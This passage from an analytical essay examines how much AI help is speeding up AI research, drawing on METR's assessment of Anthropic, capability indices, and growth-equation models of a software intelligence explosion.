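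Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure by judgement rather than by counting code. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's staff survey, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that the uplift was about 1.55, and expected well-informed Anthropic staff to put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. The case for an uplift above 2 in the spring of 2026 is therefore reasonable but far from secure, because two modest corrections would lower the estimate to about 1.6, and outsiders can't measure either one.

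### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Researchers also need experiment compute, so the next step combines labour with compute in the same way that the last one combined code with other work. Greenblatt starts from the idea that if staff worked X times as fast and also had X times the experiment compute, software progress would go X times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this means that the exponents must add up to 1. Greenblatt's best guess is

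software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute fixed, Kwa's 2.83x uplift raises software progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling software progress would require an uplift of about 3.5x.

Kwa compares these figures with Anthropic's statements about its overall pace of progress, but Greenblatt's formula covers only software. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, which AI help doesn't speed up. If software progress is 1.77 times as fast, overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, times as fast. To double overall progress, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5.3.

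The exponents are guesses too. Greenblatt calls 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", and says the same of the reverse. The range makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Software progress with 2.83x uplift | All progress with 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double all progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10 | 21 |
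| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

These figures all assume that software supplies two-thirds of progress. If it supplied two-fifths, as in the invented laboratory, doubling overall progress would take an uplift of nearly 10x even with Greenblatt's preferred exponents. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring an uplift of about 8x. Anthropic has said that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be about 40x if it means the 4x from its survey. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that figure and wants Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

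For now, the choice of function matters less than the exponents. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a CES function in which compute and labour matter equally at the start but are poor substitutes for each other (ρ = −0.4). Under this function, software progress can never go more than about six times as fast without more compute, whereas a Cobb-Douglas function has no such ceiling. But at an uplift of 2.83, the CES function multiplies the speed of software progress by 1.6, and a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents multiplies it by 1.7. At an uplift of 30, the multipliers are 3.2 and 5.5. Greenblatt trusts the simple formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

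The labour figure in the formula must also be a gain in speed. An uplift of 10 means that AI is as useful as having everyone think, type and talk ten times as fast. Greenblatt considers this much more useful than having ten times as many staff, who would have to divide up the work and wait for one another. It is also far more useful than having AI do 90% of the work, so a company's figure for the share of code that AI writes cannot go into the formula.

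Forecasters can also work backwards from an observed change in progress to the uplift behind it. If AI help alone explained the doubling that METR found at Anthropic in the year to October 2026, Greenblatt's preferred numbers would imply an uplift of about 5.3, roughly twice Kwa's estimate for the spring. Cotra, whose own rough figure is 10, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Better models may well have raised uplift that much, but compute could also explain part of the gap.

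A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic had increased experiment compute in proportion to uplift, an uplift of only 2.5 could be enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for the added compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to below half. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, the kind of data needed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of added compute.

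## Reading acceleration from the pace of model improvement

Forecasters can also estimate acceleration from how quickly the models themselves improve. This avoids most of the guesses in the earlier estimates, which start with researchers and need a guess at each step towards the models they build. Forecasters score successive models on one scale, fit a trend line to the scores, and check whether the line has become steeper. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is the historical acceleration. Forecasters must then judge how much of that acceleration AI caused.

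### Putting every model on one scale

A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) is useful only for a short time, because the best models go from failing almost all of it to passing almost all of it within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one long scale, and Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's version, the AECI, combines public and internal benchmarks, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

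Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, a model two units better scores 88%, and a model three units better scores 95%. The formula therefore treats a rise from 88% to 95% as the same amount of improvement as a rise from 50% to 73%.

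Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted C, D and α to them. Two models with no benchmark in common still share a scale, because other models' results connect the benchmarks. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume that models improve over time. The best models' fitted scores nevertheless rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

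The zero point and units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues place zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. Changing the zero point or the size of the unit doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes, because both slopes change by the same factor.

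The ratio depends on whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that temperature in Celsius has equal intervals of this kind but no measure of AI capability does. Stretching the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration, and compressing it would hide a real acceleration.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

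METR's assessment of Anthropic combined the AECI with inside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The data covered benchmark scores (including scores for unreleased models), training compute, headcount and use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

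Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade) about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The AECI supplies most of the public evidence. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

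That range illustrates Lewis's objection, since it runs from almost no change at 1.1 to a dramatic change at 2.9. The benchmark scores alone can't establish a doubling. METR's judgement also rests on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

### A jump or a steeper slope

In spring 2026 one could reasonably argue that the pace of improvement had not changed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models, scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier models. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of it. But Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

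A single jump can easily be mistaken for acceleration. Suppose a company's models gain a steady 15 points a year, apart from one extra jump of 6 points. If the jump comes halfway through a year of evenly spaced releases, the line of best fit for that year rises by 24 points, or 1.6 times the steady rate. After a second year of ordinary progress, the line of best fit for both years rises at only about 1.2 times the steady rate.

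Models after the jump are therefore the best evidence, and many of Anthropic's were unreleased. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts public and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks this rules out a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. METR was more cautious, finding that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible.

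A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model. If so, the chart has fewer independent observations than it appears to.

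Another difficulty is deciding where the trend changed. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating progress at a constant rate and letting their method choose the best-fitting point for a change in the trend. The method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time under the worst conditions. When the simulated rate did double, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. METR had other evidence for such an investigation, but it acknowledged that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

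### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the industry's best ECI score had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them when they succeed at a task.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024 but steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal models. On this account, each company sped up once, when reasoning training took hold there. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why they should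 be credited with Anthropic's.

An industry-wide trend can also steepen simply because a faster company has taken the lead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate could rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's own growth rate did.

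Figures from Anthropic's chief science officer show how far training methods can move the index without other changes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to OpenAI's publication of its trend in pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

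| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. At Anthropic's old pace, that gap would be about a year's progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3.

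A company that adopted or expanded this kind of training could therefore see its trend steepen without any help from AI in its research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has had a large effect but thinks reinforcement learning also made progress easier for a given amount of effort. The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in early 2025 and Anthropic would have to have expanded the training much later. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check how it weighed the two explanations. AI may also have helped Anthropic build the new training, in which case both are partly right.

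When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The lower estimate would also fit nostalgebraist's account, since OpenAI's models were improving quickly well before October 2025.

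The choice of benchmarks matters because companies' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with more coding tests would favour Claude. Because the method uses each benchmark's average score, even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

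### The role of training compute

Extra training compute could also have steepened Anthropic's trend, but METR is confident that it was not the cause.

Ho and colleagues compared models in Meta's Llama families that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. Their central estimate implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year from all causes. To double that pace through extra compute alone, a company would have to multiply its training compute by about 26 every year, on top of its previous growth. This is only a rough guide, because the Llama models predate large-scale reasoning training.

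Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning. But someone replying there points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Mythos and Fable could have used more, and Mythos produced the jump in the spring.

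If compute was not the main cause, algorithms must have improved. Ho and colleagues measure this improvement by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, so a result that took 600 units of compute one year would take 100 the next. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the total. That share is between the two-fifths and two-thirds that forecasters assume when they convert software progress into overall progress.

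The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gain in efficiency ranges from none to fiftyfold, and the share of progress due to algorithms ranges from about a fifth to nine-tenths. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years, which would put the share towards the top of that range. A higher share would lower the researcher uplift needed to explain a doubling to less than 5.3, the figure that follows from Greenblatt's preferred numbers.

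Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to growth in experiment compute, which could still be a cause even if training compute is not. With more experiment compute, researchers could find better algorithms even if each finished model took no more compute to train. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

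METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Brinsa describes this as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff reported a twelvefold uplift in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, and METR treats this as very loose evidence.

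The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened, and that AI became the main cause later. This view is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began, but attributes its continuation mostly to AI. So far, most of the effect comes from AI helping people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

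If the pace of model improvement doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. The multiplier for all progress is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. Greenblatt's formula implies a researcher uplift of about 3.5 from that multiplier. If AI caused only half of the increase, the multiplier would be 1.33 and the uplift would be about 2.1, close to Kwa's estimate for the spring.

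| True acceleration | Multiplier if AI caused 80% of the increase | Multiplier if AI caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

All the values in the table are compatible with what METR has published, if one accepts its range for the acceleration and allows for Tadepalli's objection. METR's central figures deserve more weight than the others because its researchers saw evidence that outsiders have not. They also don't seem to have set out to find this result, since Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The same access to evidence led METR to think that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's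 Risk Report* (2026).

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Its units are more natural than those of an index, and forecasters can look for acceleration by checking whether its doubling time gets shorter. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a speed-up of 1.75 times. Epoch AI estimates that time horizons accelerated by 40% from October 2024, less than half the 90% acceleration it found in the ECI.

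These trends also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The trend became steeper because METR's estimates for older models moved down.

*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons later grew about tenfold a year, or doubled every 110 days. The horizon at a 50% success rate grew faster than the one at 80%, although the two had previously risen together. Models may be getting better at attempting long tasks without becoming equally reliable at them, but a reader suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

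Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. This relation implies that when scores rise at the old pace of 0.55 units a year, horizons double about every four months. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the relation still holds, its models' horizons should now double about every two months.

That prediction is becoming harder to test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models scoring near the maximum. Once a model passes nearly every task, evaluators can't tell how much better its successor is.

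### What well-specified tasks leave out

In April 2026, before METR began its assessment, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and compared how well each predicted later ones. Three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth.

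The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no access to outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the result. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer. This makes performance easy to measure and the tasks easy to train on. A company could double the slope of its index by training on more of these tasks, even if its models improved no faster at everything else. For this reason, METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

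Some of the most important decisions in AI research, such as which experiments to run and whether a surprising result is worth pursuing, cannot be graded until much later, if at all. An index built from gradable tasks therefore gives little indication of how quickly AI is improving at them.

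## How a feedback loop differs from a fixed multiplier

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that ratio applies to a single period. The faster pace could hold, fade or keep rising. A forecaster who doubles the old pace and projects it forward assumes that the faster pace will hold.

The speedup from AI may not stay fixed, because when AI does the research, an improvement in this month's software adds to the effort behind next month's. AI can therefore speed up research and also make its own contribution grow faster. But ideas get harder to find, which slows research down. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

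### A laboratory staffed by copies

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two effects with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, AI does all the research, the number of chips never changes, and progress consists of writing papers. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips.

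Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two researchers can write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. The workforce doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so each efficiency doubling takes 50% longer than the last and progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose the next doubling takes only three papers instead of six. Ideas still get harder to find, but two researchers finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on, stays below eight months however many doublings are added, so in theory the laboratory completes infinitely many doublings within eight months.

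Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The larger workforce then just keeps up with the extra work, and efficiency doubles every two months indefinitely.

### The growth equation

Most models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

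For AI research, A is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant δ stands for the productivity of each researcher. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gain from adding researchers. It is normally below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 29%.

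To keep software growing at a steady rate, a company has to add researchers fast enough for L^λ to keep up with A^β. Each doubling of research effort then buys λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Full automation of AI research ties labour to software. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then C × A, where C is the compute that runs them. With C fixed, the growth rate becomes

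growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c combines the constants. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. If λ and β are equal, software keeps growing at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Here r always means λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI supplies the labour. Both versions exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. Their values otherwise differ. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.32, Ord's r is 1.28, while λ/β is about 1.9.

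In Jones's account, better technology allowed the human population to grow, and the larger population kept technology advancing even as ideas got harder to find. Ord also cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Growth in that loop accelerates, but a human population takes decades to double, whereas a company could double its AI workforce as soon as it had software that ran at half the cost.

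The derivation treats progress as running more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Eth and Davidson include intelligence by counting a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. That keeps the equation simple, but nobody yet knows how to measure such a gain.

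### Three loops and a fixed threefold speed-up

Suppose a company has just automated all of its research and adds no more chips. Its software efficiency first doubles after six months, roughly how long Eth and Davidson thought a doubling took in early 2025. The table sets λ to 0.6 and compares three values of β with a fixed multiplier of 3, which makes software efficiency double every two months.

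| | r | Each doubling takes | Doublings after 12 months | After 24 months | After 33 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, β = 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer than the last | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Loop, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time than the last | 2.1 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Loop, β = 0.32 | 1.9 | 18% less time than the last | 2.2 | 6.3 | 18 |
| Fixed multiplier of 3 | – | two months | 6 | 12 | 16.5 |

However many doublings one counts, the doubling times never add up to more than about 90 months when r is 1.2, or about 34 months when r is 1.9. When r is 0.8, the total grows without limit, and software keeps improving but ever more slowly.

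After a year, the three loops have produced almost the same progress, so an evaluator with a slightly noisy measure of software could not tell them apart. But by month 33, software is about 23 times as good as at the start if r is 0.8, about 100 times if r is 1.2, and more than 250,000 times if r is 1.9.

The fixed multiplier stays ahead of all three loops for more than two and a half years. Even with r at 1.9, the loop takes about two years to reach a doubling time of two months, and doesn't catch up in total progress until the 33rd month. Just over a month later, its doublings converge. A forecaster who expected a steady threefold speed-up would have overestimated progress for nearly the whole period and then underestimated it enormously.

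A company could also get both effects, because full automation would probably raise the pace at once by adding a great deal of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could add the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. They divide the around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the about 500,000 that models used in one benchmark on research tasks lasting up to eight hours.

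This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that early systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Their rough guess is that the extra labour would shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two months.

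If the first doubling took two months instead of six, all the times in the example would be a third as long. The doublings would converge after about 30 months with r at 1.2, and after about 11 months with r at 1.9. With r at 0.8, software would at first double every two months, slowing to every six months after about three years. By then it would have improved about 1,500-fold, so a fizzle can still bring a great deal of progress.

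Eth and Davidson give a more extreme case, in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year brings about 30 doublings, which they equate to five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year brings only a year and a half of progress at that rate.

### Why small errors in r matter

An error in r can change a forecast far more than an error in a fixed multiplier, particularly when r is close to 1. If the true multiplier is 3.3 and a forecaster uses 3, every predicted wait is about a tenth too long. In the example with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, the doublings converge after 7.5 years if r is 1.2, after about 13.5 years if it is 1.1, after more than 25 years if it is 1.05, and never if it is exactly 1.

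The timing also depends on λ itself. If r stays at 1.2 but λ is 1, meaning researchers never duplicate one another's work, the doublings converge after 55 months rather than 90. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but forecasting a date requires both numbers.

These models can be taken seriously without believing in infinite progress. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it, and compares the models to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but fails later, when something limits it. The date at which a model reaches infinity is therefore best read as a time by which some factor outside the model must have begun to limit growth. Accelerating growth also doesn't have to become infinite at a particular date. If each AI researcher's contribution grew only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, software would grow faster than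 any exponential but stay finite at every date.

How much progress comes before then depends on how long r stays above 1. At the physical limits of the hardware, r must fall to zero, since no amount of research would improve the software. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 100 times as many, which would leave room for six or seven doublings of training efficiency just to match a human brain. That comparison depends on very rough estimates of how much computation a brain does. r is more likely to still be above 1 if companies automate research sooner, because they will have used up less of the available improvement.

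### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a study in which the median rate of improvement was 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Employment in programming and the number of computing degrees each grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

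Dividing one growth rate by another can mislead. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that this method probably overstates the returns substantially for computer chess. They used more careful statistical methods to estimate r for five kinds of software. The table gives their 90% intervals and the central values that Eth and Davidson quote from the same work.

| Software | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
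|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |

Chess has the best data, because the ratings of the chess program Stockfish show its progress over time. It is also the only field with a central estimate below 1. Even for chess, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that effort and progress were influencing each other. If programmers put more work into a project when it is going well, some of the apparent effect of effort on progress is actually an effect of progress on effort.

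Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, which is closest to modern AI. Linear programming and SAT solvers seldom use deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and the chess software in the study did not use it either. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs rather than how much compute.

They then raise the estimates to account for two kinds of progress that the data mostly leave out: improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting or tools, and new capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones. They think each could as much as double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware, because the historical gains came while researchers had more and more compute.

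That range includes both a feedback loop that quickly dies out and one that accelerates rapidly. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60% if hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene, though they hesitated to publish the number in case readers took it too literally. The upward adjustments are judgement calls, and without them the computer vision estimate would have been much closer to 1 before any correction for compute.

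Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because some of the gains attributed to research came partly from manufacturing experience and larger factories. They still show that a technology can have returns well above 1 for decades. Chips have not produced an explosion by themselves, because people did most of the research and better chips did not automatically add more researchers.

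### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers tagged with natural language processing and deep learning. They measured output by how quickly each field had reduced the resources needed for a given result. They had only one average growth rate for each field, not yearly figures.

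They combined these figures using Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. They chose a wide starting range centred on steady exponential growth, to avoid favouring an explosion from the outset.

The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both contain all three values of r in the worked example, so the data for those fields are consistent with both a loop that fades and one that runs away in under three years.

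The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because they don't account for mistakes about which research to count. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of linking neural network layers that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers leaves out that research, but adding every vision paper would include much that never helped language models. Chan and colleagues note that this kind of error matters when the omitted research grew at a different rate from the counted research.

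Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed software efficiency grew threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold.

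That result depends heavily on the figure for software. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, the same calculation would give about 1.6. The calculation also leaves out academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Including academic research would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r.

A more serious problem for both methods is that compute was growing quickly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. An estimate that attributes all of that gain to researchers will be too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and Whitfill calculate that under a Cobb-Douglas function, fixed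 compute would cut all their estimates to about a third of their size, putting every one below 1.

The studies may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the compute needed to *train* a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at similar rates, and cite an OpenAI study of image recognition in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Chan and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Better training can also produce a smarter model instead of one that needs less compute. If one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, the true r could be higher than the estimates.

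Economists developed Jones's equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an automated company might increase its research labour a thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill show that the equation must fail at some point, because it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. They think analysts have already learned most of what they can from the historical data, and recommend experiments instead, such as randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

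On this evidence, r above 1 is quite plausible for language models if compute keeps growing, but the case is much weaker if compute stays fixed. The central estimates alone do not make an explosion the expected outcome.

### A tenfold faster pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which is 2^0.39 or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

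For growth to become ten times as fast, software must double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, based on the roughly sixfold yearly gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They round up to nine doublings, which together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

or about a year and a half. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

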